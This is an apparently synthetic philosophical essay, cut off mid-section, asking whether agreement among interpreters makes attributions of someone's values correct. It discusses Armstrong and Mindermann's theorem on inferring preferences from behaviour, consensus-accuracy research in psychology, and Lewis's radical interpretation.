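# Does Agreement Among Human Interpreters Make an Attribution of Values Correct?

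## What it means for an attribution of values to be correct

An attribution of values is a claim about what someone wants or cares about, usually based almost entirely on behaviour. Suppose a man resolves in January to save money, then buys an expensive watch in March. One friend concludes that he values the watch more than the savings, despite what he told people in January. Another thinks he gave in to an impulse he does not endorse and that he still cares more about saving. Both friends know the same facts about him, and both accounts fit those facts.

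People who hear such a story with a few more details often interpret it the same way. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether their agreement helps make the interpretation correct. The question is now also a practical one in artificial intelligence, where engineers build systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. The interpreter is the person or model that makes the attribution, and the target is the person or system whose values are in question.

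### Policy, reward function and planner

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward, has exact terms for the friends' disagreement. A *policy* is the full rule for what an agent does in each situation, including situations it never meets; observed behaviour is a sample of it. A *reward function* represents what the agent values by giving a numerical score to each state of the world and each action. A *planner* is the process, rational or biased, that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a pair of planner and reward function, written p(R) = π, where the planner p takes the reward function R and returns the policy π. Any pair that returns the man's actual policy is a candidate account of him.

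Two such pairs can produce identical behaviour even when their reward functions rank the watch and the money in opposite orders, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the man scores owning the watch at 0.8 and keeping the money at 0.5, and his planner picks the highest-scoring option he knows about. In January he has not seen the watch, so he resolves to save. In March he sees it and buys it. Now suppose instead that he scores the watch at 0.3 and the money at 0.6, and that his planner adds 0.5 to any tempting thing in front of him. In January nothing tempts him, so he resolves to save. In March he sees the watch, its score rises to 0.8 against 0.6 for the money, and he buys it.

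More observation helps less than one would expect. If he returns the watch the next morning, the impulse reading looks better, but a contrived reward function that scores watches highly in the afternoon and poorly at breakfast also fits. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a policy does not single out one pair. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls sets of preferences that differ in this way "prediction-identical".

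Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from demonstrations, has faced a version of this problem from the start. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many reward functions yield the same observed behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed choosing among them with a margin rule, which requires the expert's total reward to exceed that of any alternative policy by a set amount. The rule makes sense for experts, but applied to the man with the watch, it would attribute a love of watches to him, because it assumes that he is good at getting what he wants. Separating what an agent wants from how well it pursues it also matters when the agent is a machine. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's preferences over outcomes from its evaluation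 of actions, because the same preferences can give an action a different value under different assumptions about planning.

A machine that acts on the man's behalf has to take a position on whether his purchases reflect his values, even though it could forecast them without one. If he values watches more than savings, an assistant with access to his bank account should alert him to the next sale; if he is prone to impulses he regrets, it should perhaps hold the payment for a day. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that observes its owner's eating patterns and is meant to keep the kitchen stocked accordingly. If the owner finishes the biscuits every night at eleven, the pantry must either order more or stop ordering them, and either choice relies on an assumption about why the owner eats them. Recommender systems already face this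 problem, because they predict clicks in order to identify preferences, and people can click mindlessly. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that such algorithms fail to reflect users' preferences when psychological biases affect users' decisions, and that the remedy lies in psychology, since the algorithms are already accurate and sophisticated.

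People constantly make the same kind of inference, almost without noticing. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student liked the small classes and the liberal arts focus, rather than names early in the alphabet. Yet the choice fits both explanations, and the standard statistical model for learning preferences from choices treats them as equally plausible. Human interpreters evidently rely on assumptions that the behaviour itself does not supply. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's judgements of one another's preferences and lapses often agree, so they must share these assumptions to some extent.

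### Three claims about agreement

Suppose five friends of the man with the watch all think he gave in to an impulse. The claim that their agreement settles the question can mean at least three things, and the arguments for one of them give little support to the others.

Saying that agreement makes an attribution correct can mean that agreement is *evidence* of correctness. On this reading, what a person values is a fact that doesn't depend on what their friends think, and the friends' agreement is evidence of it, much as matching accounts from several witnesses are evidence of what happened. A single unanimous mistake would not refute this claim, because evidence can mislead. The claim would be refuted if a separate test showed that attributions interpreters agree on are right no more often than those they disagree on.

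Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human (2021), in *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments*, tested whether consensus predicts accuracy in judgements of personality, social class, political affiliation and other attributes. They pooled 497,780 judgements of 3,847 targets and measured consensus by how much of the variation in judgements came from differences between the targets. For most attributes they took the target's own report as the truth. On rating scales, the slope linking that truth to the judgements was .069 where consensus was high and .008 where it was low. On either/or judgements it was 1.08 where consensus was high and slightly negative where it was low, meaning that people did worse than chance when consensus was low. Consensus therefore predicted accuracy in a test that could have shown otherwise. But few of the attributes were values, and they acknowledge that many of the pooled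 studies concerned judgements already expected, for some reason, to be accurate. They also note that people agree about who looks trustworthy, but that this agreement does not make them accurate.

"This settles it" can also mean that agreement is the *standard*. On this view, an attribution is correct just by being the shared reading, and the friends have nothing further to be right or wrong about. Table manners work roughly like this. If everyone in a community considers a gesture polite, it is polite there, and a visitor who insists that they are all mistaken has misunderstood what politeness is.

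Survey data of the kind Bjornsdottir and colleagues collected cannot refute the claim about the standard, because its defender need not accept the target's own report as the truth. A better counterexample would be a case in which everyone agrees and it still makes sense to think that everyone is wrong. Imagine that a letter turns up showing that the man had planned for months to buy the watch for his brother. The five friends drop their reading and conclude that they had been mistaken all along. The defender can reasonably answer that the standard was always the agreement interpreters would reach if they knew everything relevant. But then the friends' actual agreement is again only evidence, this time of what better-informed interpreters would agree on. A harder case for the amended claim is one in which two groups of fully informed interpreters each agree among themselves, but on opposite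 readings. The defender must then either pick a group on grounds other than agreement or accept that what the man values depends on who is reading him.

Psychologists have debated a related view, constructivism, which holds that all interpretations are social constructions and none is more accurate than another. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, David Funder says there was little research on the accuracy of personality judgements for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, largely because nobody could see how to decide which judgements were right. Constructivism contributed to this lull. Funder rejects it in favour of critical realism, under which researchers gather whatever information bears on a judgement and make the best determination they can. Jussim calls constructivist accounts of accuracy incoherent. Neither criticism fully applies to the claim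 that agreement is the standard of correctness, because constructivism, as Funder describes it, leaves no room for anyone to be mistaken. On the agreement view, a lone dissenter is mistaken, although the group as a whole cannot be.

Lastly, "this settles it" can mean that agreement is a workable substitute where no fact can be had. If the man dies, his family may have to decide whether he would have wanted the watch sold, and they may go with the reading that most of them share. They need not believe that this reading is correct, or that any reading is, only that they have to decide and this is a sensible way to do it. The claim fails if a fact was available after all, such as the letter in the drawer, or if another procedure would serve the family better. A coin toss is quicker and just as impartial, so a defender of the claim has to name an advantage that agreement has over it. One answer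 is that everyone can live with a shared decision, which supports the claim without treating agreement as evidence. But a defender who answers that the family is more likely than the coin to be right is treating agreement as evidence again, and must show that it makes a reading more likely to be correct.

### Reliability, validity and shared error

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. *Reliability* is how far repeated or different judgements give the same result. *Validity* is how far a judgement or test captures what its users want it to capture. In a statistics textbook, Navarro and Foxcroft illustrate the difference with someone who repeatedly steps on a bathroom scale while holding a sack of potatoes and gets the same wrong weight every time.

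A man who weighs 70 kilograms steps on three scales from a faulty batch that reads four kilograms too heavy. The readings are 74.1, 73.9 and 74.0. Each is the sum of his true weight, the batch's four-kilogram error and a small random error particular to that scale. Averaging over more scales from the batch would shrink the random error towards zero but leave the four-kilogram error unchanged. The closeness of the readings is evidence about the random errors but not about the shared fault, so he would be wrong to take it as confirmation of his weight.

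Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate* classes a constant fault like this as bias, and uses "validity" for whether an instrument measures the right property. Its example of a reliable but invalid measurement is the nineteenth-century use of skull volume to gauge intelligence. With values, the two failures are hard to tell apart because both can look like unanimity from outside. The man's friends might all overrate how much he likes luxury, which is bias, or they might all report how they themselves would feel about the watch, which is measuring the wrong property.

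A *shared error* is a mistake that several interpreters make because they use the same method or assumptions. There is good evidence that people make such errors about values. In six studies with 2,225 participants in all, Ginosar Yaari, Katsoty and colleagues (2024), in *Wishful Perceiving*, asked people to report their own values and to describe a spouse, partner, parent, child or friend, who also gave a self-description. People's own values influenced how they described the other person, even after the researchers controlled for that person's self-description. A group of friends with similar values would therefore tend to agree about the man with the watch partly because they resemble each other. Jung, Moon and Nelson (2020), in *Overestimating the Valuations and Preferences of Others*, found across 12 studies with 17,594 participants that people overestimated others' valuations and preferences.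 Because this error has a constant direction, five friends who were asked what the man would pay for the watch could easily converge on a figure that is too high.

In *The Effect of Information on Consensus and Accuracy in Personality Judgment*, Blackman and Funder (1998) found that judges of personality could become more accurate without agreeing significantly more with each other. In their experiment, 360 people each watched a videotape of one of six targets, for between five and thirty minutes, and then described the target's personality. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, the average correlation among the judges' descriptions did not change significantly, at .24 after five minutes and .26 after thirty. Their correlation with the targets' descriptions of themselves had a small but significant rise, from .21 to .27. Funder attributes the early agreement to stereotypes the judges shared,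 and thinks longer viewing replaced these with more accurate impressions without increasing agreement.

### Independent checks

An *independent check* on interpreters is a test that could show they are wrong and that does not rely on the assumptions they share. The man with three faulty scales could use a doctor's balance as an independent check, but not a fourth scale from the same batch. For the five friends, the letter about the brother is an independent check, though a sixth friend from the same circle probably is not. A theory that can explain away whatever the man they are interpreting does next is not a check either, because nothing could count against it. A check is always independent of some particular assumption, not of every assumption. The doctor's balance does not share the faulty batch's defect, but it would mislead on a sloping floor just as the bathroom scales would.

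Psychologists often count agreement among the criteria of accuracy. The W. W. Norton chapter pairs it with the prediction of behaviour, and Jussim lists it with objective measures and the behaviour of the person being judged. Including agreement is sensible when several kinds of information support the same conclusion. But agreement can't be used to test its own value as a criterion, so that requires other checks.

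One possible standard of correctness is the target's own report, such as the man's answer when asked whether he regrets the watch. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (2014) reports median correlations above .65, after correction for measurement error, between people's accounts of their own values and the ratings of others who knew them well. This is compatible with the bias that Ginosar Yaari and colleagues found, since a friend can track a man's values fairly closely and still skew them towards the friend's own values. The 2014 study also recommends using others' ratings to validate self-reports, which is the reverse of using self-reports to check others' ratings.

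Another possible standard is whether the attribution predicts behaviour. If the friends call someone conscientious, and that person then turns up on time to nearly every class for three semesters, this supports their judgement. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method for inferring preferences on choices withheld from the model, about moral dilemmas in one experiment and films in another. They also used the target's own word by letting participants edit, in plain language, what the model had inferred about them, and the edits made its predictions more accurate.

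The remaining candidate is a goal that an experimenter sets before anyone sees the target act, for instance by programming a simulated character with a reward function and planner. The experimenter then compares the interpreters' answers with that goal.

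## Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and the reply that people read each other easily

The friends of the man with the watch have only his behaviour to go on, whereas anyone can look up a simulated character's reward function in the code. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much interpreters in the friends' position could work out if they saw all of his behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis had raised an earlier form of this question. Armstrong's online essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* starts with an agent so simple that an observer can know its entire algorithm.

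### An agent with two buttons

The agent, H, can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). Only outsiders can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. If someone presses X, H switches to B(1), and another press of X switches it back. After many turns, H shuts off.

Armstrong lists three natural candidates for what H wants. R(0) counts presses of B(0), and R(1) counts presses of B(1). R(2) counts presses of B(0) while the number of X presses is even, and presses of B(1) while it is odd. Suppose H runs for ten turns and an outsider presses X once, after the fourth. H scores 4 on R(0), 6 on R(1) and 10 on R(2).

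Each candidate implies a different account of what X does. If H wants R(0), then X overrides its wishes, much as coercive brain surgery would. If H wants R(1), then X frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. If H wants R(2), then it is fully rational, and X switches which button gives it pleasure. Given a suitable planner, each account predicts the same button presses, whatever the outsiders do. The perfect score on R(2) is no reason to prefer it, because an interpreter can get a perfect score by assuming that H never fails.

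Some readers of the essay thought H too crude to have values. One asked what the values of a retractable pen were, since it also changes what it does when someone presses a button. Armstrong replied that many human values behave like H, shifting with considerations whose relevance people are unsure of. For example, a woman might go out every night until she has a child and then stay in. Her friends could say that the child took away the life she wanted, gave her an excuse to live as she had always wanted, or changed what she wanted.

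### The theorem and three degenerate pairs

The general result does not depend on H being simple. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows both the environment and the policy π perfectly, so further observation would not help. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that one planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Compatibility therefore places no restriction on R, and the behaviour of the man with the watch is consistent with his wanting anything, including to die penniless.

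This matters to anyone who acts on his behalf. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Using a result that Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy an assistant follows, the man might have a reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)

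Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. One combines the *indifferent* planner p_π, which ignores its input and outputs π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. This pair describes a man who saves and shops even though he values nothing.

Another pair uses the *greedy* planner p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to the action that the policy takes and 0 to every other action. The man then wants only to do what he does, which is to resolve to save in January and to buy a watch in March. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar pair for agents who choose with some randomness. If each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, the pair fits the agent's behaviour perfectly.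 But rewards that fit equally well in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another.

The last pair negates both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the *anti-greedy* planner −p_g picks the action with the lowest reward. They combine it with −R_π, which gives −1 to whatever the man does and 0 to the alternatives. The minus signs cancel, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π. On this account, he hates everything he does and always picks the worst option.

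### Why simplicity does not remove them

Nobody would seriously describe a friend in any of these ways. The accounts seem contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler hypotheses to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

A short program can compute π from the simplest compatible pair by applying its planner to its reward function. A second short program can then turn π into a degenerate pair, either by wrapping π in the indifferent planner and attaching a zero reward function, or by building R_π and attaching the instruction to maximise it. Neither program contains any information about the man, so each degenerate pair is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair. If the simplest pair took a million bits to write down and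 these programs added 300, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,300 bits.

The same reasoning applies to any pair (p, R) and its reverse (−p, −R). Two minus signs turn either pair into the other, so their complexities are nearly equal. Whichever reading of the man his friends favour, there is another of about the same length on which he wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

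An appendix to the paper has a more lifelike case of opposite rewards. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings and tens. She loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice people could tell which motive she had by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but add that people who do this are already making a great many *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions that favour some compatible pairs over others and that no observation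 can supply.

The simplicity result is limited because complexity depends on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the friends' favourite pair could be written as the single character 0. The proofs therefore cover only "reasonable" languages, in which the basic operations are short. Even in these languages, a small constant difference in length can matter. If a prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, ten bits make a difference of about a thousand to one. Such a prior could strongly favour a pair over its reverse for a reason that has nothing to do with the man, such as the language having a shorter instruction for maximising than for minimising.

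Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. A penalty for running time wouldn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow hybrids that are indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the splits people would endorse are *more* complex than the degenerate ones. It defines a reasonable split as one "compatible with human judgements about rationality", so human judgement picks out the right answer from the start. The paper calls its arguments for the claim "mostly qualitative". A reasonable split has to quantify every bias and account for details such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they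 will pay for wine. It also has to settle cases where people disagree about what is rational, or change their minds after hearing an argument. And nobody has found a simple recipe for such a split, despite a very long search.

A referee for the conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper called an earlier version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found their later explanation convincing. The published paper presents the assumption as a conjecture. One can still doubt it, because the policy is also very complex, and the reasonable split might be the shortest way to generate it. Simplicity would then favour the reasonable split, but its reverse would be more complex by at most the small constant.

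### The reply from everyday life

Armstrong raised the most natural objection to the theorem himself in a later essay, *Is my result wrong*. Every day, people infer what others want from how they behave. Those others often confirm the inferences, which also help predict what they will do next. So people seem to routinely do what the theorem rules out.

His answer is that people have the missing assumptions built in. Each person has an *empathy module*, E, which takes someone's behaviour and returns an estimate of their preferences, and a *prediction module*, P, which uses that estimate to forecast what they will do. Evolution is lazy, he suggests, so the modules vary little from person to person. If h_K is the history of K's behaviour in typical circumstances, two onlookers H and J will read it in much the same way. K also has private access to K's own deliberations, an internal history ȟ_K,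 and reads it with a module of the same make:

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

The first of these approximate equalities is the agreement among the man's friends, and the second is his own agreement with them when he says that he gave in to an impulse. P then forecasts well because it evolved together with E. Armstrong concludes that the theorem and the objection are both correct, because nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but people can do so using the assumptions that humans share.

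One commenter objected that people overestimate their skill at reading each other and settle for crude interpretations such as "he just wants money". Armstrong granted this but answered that people still agree far more than random agents would. That is hard to deny and needs an explanation. The modules are a plausible one, although Armstrong offers them as an interpretation and reports no experiment that tests it.

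If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for treating agreement as evidence. H and J agree because their modules are alike, and they would agree just as closely if both modules were wrong in the same way, like the bathroom scales from the faulty batch. The man's own word is a better check, because he knows things about his deliberations in the shop that his friends do not, and he can correct them if they misjudged what he was thinking. But he uses the same module to decide whether what went through his mind was a desire or a lapse, so his word is not an independent check on that judgment.

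Imagine a community whose members all have the reversed module. When they see a hungry man eat, they think that he hates food and is hopeless at avoiding it, and he thinks so too. They agree with one another as much as real people do, and they predict his meals just as well. If they try to help him get what they think he wants, they take his plate away, so they aren't merely using the word "hate" to mean "want".

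### What successful prediction can test

Prediction is an independent check on whether the man's friends know his policy, because his next purchase does not depend on what they think. If they expect him to save for the rest of the year and he buys a second watch in June, they were wrong about something. This test is valuable because real interpreters see only a sample of behaviour. Wojtowicz and colleagues used it when they withheld some choices from their model.

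It cannot separate accounts that yield the same policy. Write D for everything the man does. If (p, R) and (p′, R′) are both compatible with his policy, they give D the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative standing where it was:

P(p, R | D) / P(p′, R′ | D) = P(p, R) / P(p′, R′)

One friend thinks the man gives in to temptation when he is tired, and another thinks he values luxuries more when he is tired. Both will correctly predict a purchase after a long week. The purchase supports both explanations equally, however many times the friends repeat the test.

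Good predictions nevertheless feel like confirmation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong explains this feeling by how people predict. They work out someone's goals first and base their prediction on those goals, so a correct prediction seems to confirm them. He thinks this is a fact about the person who predicts. People find "Thor is angry" an easy explanation of thunder because they have the machinery for understanding anger, though that explanation is much more complex than electromagnetism.

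Several proofs from 2026 reach similar conclusions in other settings. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same distribution of records about a person but differ in which action is best for that person. Any procedure that sees only the records must behave identically in both worlds. Its chances of choosing the right action in each therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. If the friends see only the records, "do what all the friends agree on" is such a procedure, and their unanimity cannot improve the bound. The paper stresses that this does not make it impossible to learn someone's preferences.

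*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) concerns pairwise comparisons, the usual training data for reward models. People's choices depend on how much they value each option, how closely they attend to the comparison and what they pick by default. For any set of values and any degrees of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. A larger model, more comparisons or a prior over rewards cannot recover what people would prefer on reflection unless something else separates the effects of values, attention and defaults.

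Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a user who repeatedly chooses among gambles and misperceives the outcomes. Suppose two slot machines pay out 20% and 60% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all losses for wins. To this user, the machines seem to pay out 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose machines really paid out at those rates would make the same choices with the same probabilities, if both users started with the same beliefs and followed the same learning rule. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user is biased.

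The observer can do better by intervening, at least for some biases. Biechy and colleagues let the observer force a run of losses on one machine. An unbiased user learns from the losses and moves to another machine, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains them away and stays. The proof assumes that the user is one of two specified types and covers only a particular form of confirmation bias. The same test can fail when the user misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, and their policy already includes what the person would do under every intervention, so their theorem still applies to such experiments.

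Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that how much an observer can learn depends on what it assumes about the planner. Their observer watches someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for the viewer but not how much the viewer values the rest. If it assumes a specific formula linking the viewer's estimates to the probability of each choice, and that those estimates converge on the truth, it can recover the values themselves, except for a constant that could be added to all of them without changing the choices. Economists also infer beliefs from assumed rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of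 professional tennis players in which researchers set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred what servers believed about their chances.

### Bias or taste

Armstrong proposes adopting the shared reading as an assumption when inferring human values. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he assumes, roughly, that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that person's actual preferences and rationality. He illustrates this with judgements that almost everyone would accept. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans.

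Armstrong in effect assumes that agreement among interpreters is evidence that an attribution is correct. He does not infer this from a record of successful attributions, and by his own theorem he could not, because behaviour can't show which attributions succeeded.

His favourite test case is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. In the classic experiment, people think of the last digits of their social security number and then say what they would pay for a box of chocolates. Those with higher digits offer more. Nearly everyone calls this a bias. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares it with two other situations in which one detail changes what people will pay. They will pay less to a rude vendor than to a polite one, and less for disgusting chocolates than for delicious ones. He expects almost everyone to call the preference for delicious chocolates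 genuine, and people to disagree with each other about the rude vendor. He had not run an experiment to test these predictions.

The behaviour has the same form in all three cases, so something else must explain the different verdicts. *Normative assumptions* suggests that people call a choice irrational when it changes for reasons they consider irrelevant. A random number in a quiet classroom engages no emotion and plays no part in the stories people tell about themselves. An insult engages emotion and plays a part in those stories, and Armstrong thinks it perfectly rational to let it affect the price if the whole exchange is to be broadcast. A commenter pointed out that someone could enjoy anchoring on numbers and pay for the pleasure, as others pay to see a film. The only answer is that people do not generally care about anchoring in that way, which is again a judgement about human values.

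A mistaken attribution can get a preference backwards. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a buyer offers €40 for milk chocolate that the seller calls "sweet" and €30 for dark chocolate that the seller calls "sour". The buyer may prefer milk chocolate, or may value the dark at €40 and the milk at €30, with "sweet" raising the bid for milk by €10 and "sour" lowering the bid for dark by the same amount. Someone choosing a present for this buyer would need to know which explanation is correct.

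Armstrong also tried to find the difference between a preference and a bias inside the agent. In *Anchoring vs taste*, an agent watches a film scene and then prices a chocolate bar at £1 or £3. In one scenario, the price depends on whether a wheel in the film lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, it depends on whether the bar in the film has nuts. The agent consists of a *modeller*, which lists the important features of the situation, and an *assessor*, which returns a price. Armstrong adds the normative assumption that whatever the modeller leaves off its list is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. In a human-like agent, the modeller lists the nuts and leaves out the wheel, so the nuts are a preference and the wheel is a bias. He also describes a second agent that sets the same prices but whose modeller lists the wheel and leaves out the nuts, which makes the wheel a preference and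 the nuts a bias.

People who watched the second agent set its prices would presumably all agree that the wheel had biased it, and by Armstrong's rule they would all be wrong. The agent's internal structure, which they never saw, reveals the mistake. But the rule itself depends partly on human judgement. People find it appealing because it matches the judgements they already accept about human-like agents. Applying it also requires someone to identify correctly which part of the agent is the modeller and what its signals mean, which is much harder in a brain than in a diagram.

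Asking people directly runs into the same difficulty, because they sometimes lie or deceive themselves. *Normative assumptions* considers training a system to discount such statements, using a database in which people have labelled the lies. Armstrong objects that the labels are human judgements too, so using them is "just asking humans again".

### Preference as a stance

Armstrong's conclusion from this goes beyond the theorem. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he holds that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, and that no fact about the world makes it true. He builds on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating an object as a rational agent in order to predict it. The purpose of Armstrong's preference stance is instead to work out what would satisfy the agent. People take this stance towards one another by instinct,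 and he thinks this is why preferences seem to be part of the world.

Two papers support a similar conclusion about goals in general. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its internal states. One reason is that neither method can show whether a system is pursuing a given goal or a more finely specified version of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that almost any system with inputs and outputs can count as goal-directed, and that whether its goals are meaningful depends on an arbitrary reference point. But dependence on a reference point does not make every answer equally good. A passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured from the train or the platform, but there is a correct figure for each.

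A commenter on *Is my result wrong* compared values to the files on a computer. Someone who could simulate every transistor would never need to mention files, yet computers do have them. The commenter argued that changing a few words in the theorem would let one "prove" that they don't. On this view, the theorem lacks a link between values and anything observable, and an assumption such as "people's actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would" supplies an imperfect but meaningful one.

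That is a normative assumption, and it rules out the anti-greedy planner by stipulation, so the commenter has not refuted the theorem. The comparison does cast doubt on the stance view, because reading a disk also requires a convention, and nobody concludes that files exist only in the reader's interpretation. But an engineer can check a reading of the disk against what the machine does with it, because the operating system itself uses the directory to find data. We don't yet know whether anything in the brain separates values from lapses as neatly.

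Another commenter, Veedrac, objected that the theorem compares descriptions when it should compare people. Even if (p, R) and (−p, −R) are equally simple to write down, a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes may be simpler than one who incompetently pursues bad ones. In Veedrac's analogy, a program that descends a height map is about as short as one that climbs the inverted map, but a physical system that descends a real mountain can be much simpler than one that climbs its inverse. Veedrac expected a similar asymmetry in people because bad experiences feel different from good ones.

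Armstrong replied that the objection presents an interpretation as a fact. He argued that people find the ordinary reading easier because of their own empathy machinery, and that this does not make it more likely to be true. But his reply assumes the stance view, which Veedrac was questioning. The theorem covers only what follows from a policy, and a difference between pain and pleasure in the brain would be evidence of another kind. Using that evidence would require the further assumption that people generally want to avoid pain. Few people would dispute this, but it is still an assumption about what people want. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* made the underlying point that a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it.

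The stance view also fits poorly with the idea that agreement is the *standard* of correctness. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts people perfectly and concludes that they are fully rational. "It would not be wrong," he writes. If the shared human reading were the standard, the AI would be wrong, since almost no one thinks people are fully rational. Yet in his own normative assumption he calls human readings "informative", and it is unclear what they could be informative about if there is no fact to discover. In *Is my result wrong*, he writes that he will assume such a principle, or define it to be true, because it agrees with intuition. This suggests that he treats the shared reading as a sensible choice for people who have to settle on something.

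### Where the shared reading gives out

Armstrong acknowledges that the modules work well only in typical situations, though he uses "typical" broadly. He counts the characters in *Star Trek* as highly typical because they are slight variations on modern humans. Even the people of seventh-century China, whose ideas about hierarchy and good behaviour would seem very alien today, are typical compared with the minds that could exist. He expects empathy to start failing with AI systems, merged humans and AIs, and people who can alter their own minds at will. The modules also differ somewhat between individuals and cultures. Americans and Indians, for example, tend to explain the same behaviour differently.

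Even a man who turns red and throws a punch is easy to read only for other humans. A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* wondered whether an outside observer would see a friend having a tantrum, an actor on a stage or someone who intends to kill. An AI without the module that humans use to interpret each other would have to get its assumptions from somewhere else, perhaps from human text.

Armstrong recommends that people trying to understand other people trust their gut. He thinks the theorem matters more to programmers of powerful AI, who may build their own readings into a system without noticing. In his example, programmers make a clickbait detector by collecting examples of clickbait, training a neural network on them and adjusting it until its classifications look right. At each step they rely on their own sense of which articles people click on but do not really want to read.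 He accepts this where people's judgements are similar, but he expects such a system to do badly in new situations and sometimes with new people. When a reader asked how he knew, he answered that chessmasters had not found it easy to write chess programs, and that those programs had not generalised to other games. He agreed that it would be good to run the experiment.

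## Lewis's Karl and the ideal interpreter

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that interpreters need assumptions that behaviour cannot supply, but their theorem leaves open which assumptions to make. David Lewis had drawn up a list of such assumptions more than forty years earlier. His *Radical Interpretation* (1974) imagines getting to know a man called Karl from scratch. The starting point is P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system. P covers how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. The problem is to work out from P what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

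Lewis wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts about Karl make it true that he wants one thing and not another. He did not mean the task of interpreting Karl to be a practical one. He sometimes writes of a "mighty knower" who works out the answer from P, but only to dramatise the problem, and his argument does not require such an interpreter to exist. He does assume that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings.

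### Six constraints on a reading of Karl

Suppose Karl sees a lion, shouts "Ionlay!" (a word Lewis invents for Karl's language) and climbs a tree. On the ordinary reading, Karl wants to live and believes lions catch people more easily on the ground. On a rival reading, he wants to be eaten and believes lions catch people more easily in trees.

Lewis's *Rationalization Principle* requires an interpreter to ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what his body does. Of the things he could have done, the one he does should have the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. Suppose that, on the ordinary reading, Karl values being eaten at −100 and escaping at 0, and believes he has a 10% chance of being eaten in the tree and a 60% chance on the ground. Climbing is then worth −10 to him and staying −60. If, on the rival reading, he values being eaten at +100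 and believes the chances are reversed, climbing is worth 60 and staying 10. The principle permits both readings because climbing is the better choice on each. It excludes a reading on which Karl wants to be eaten, knows that the tree is safer and climbs it anyway. Someone who assumed Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-greedy planner would interpret him that way.

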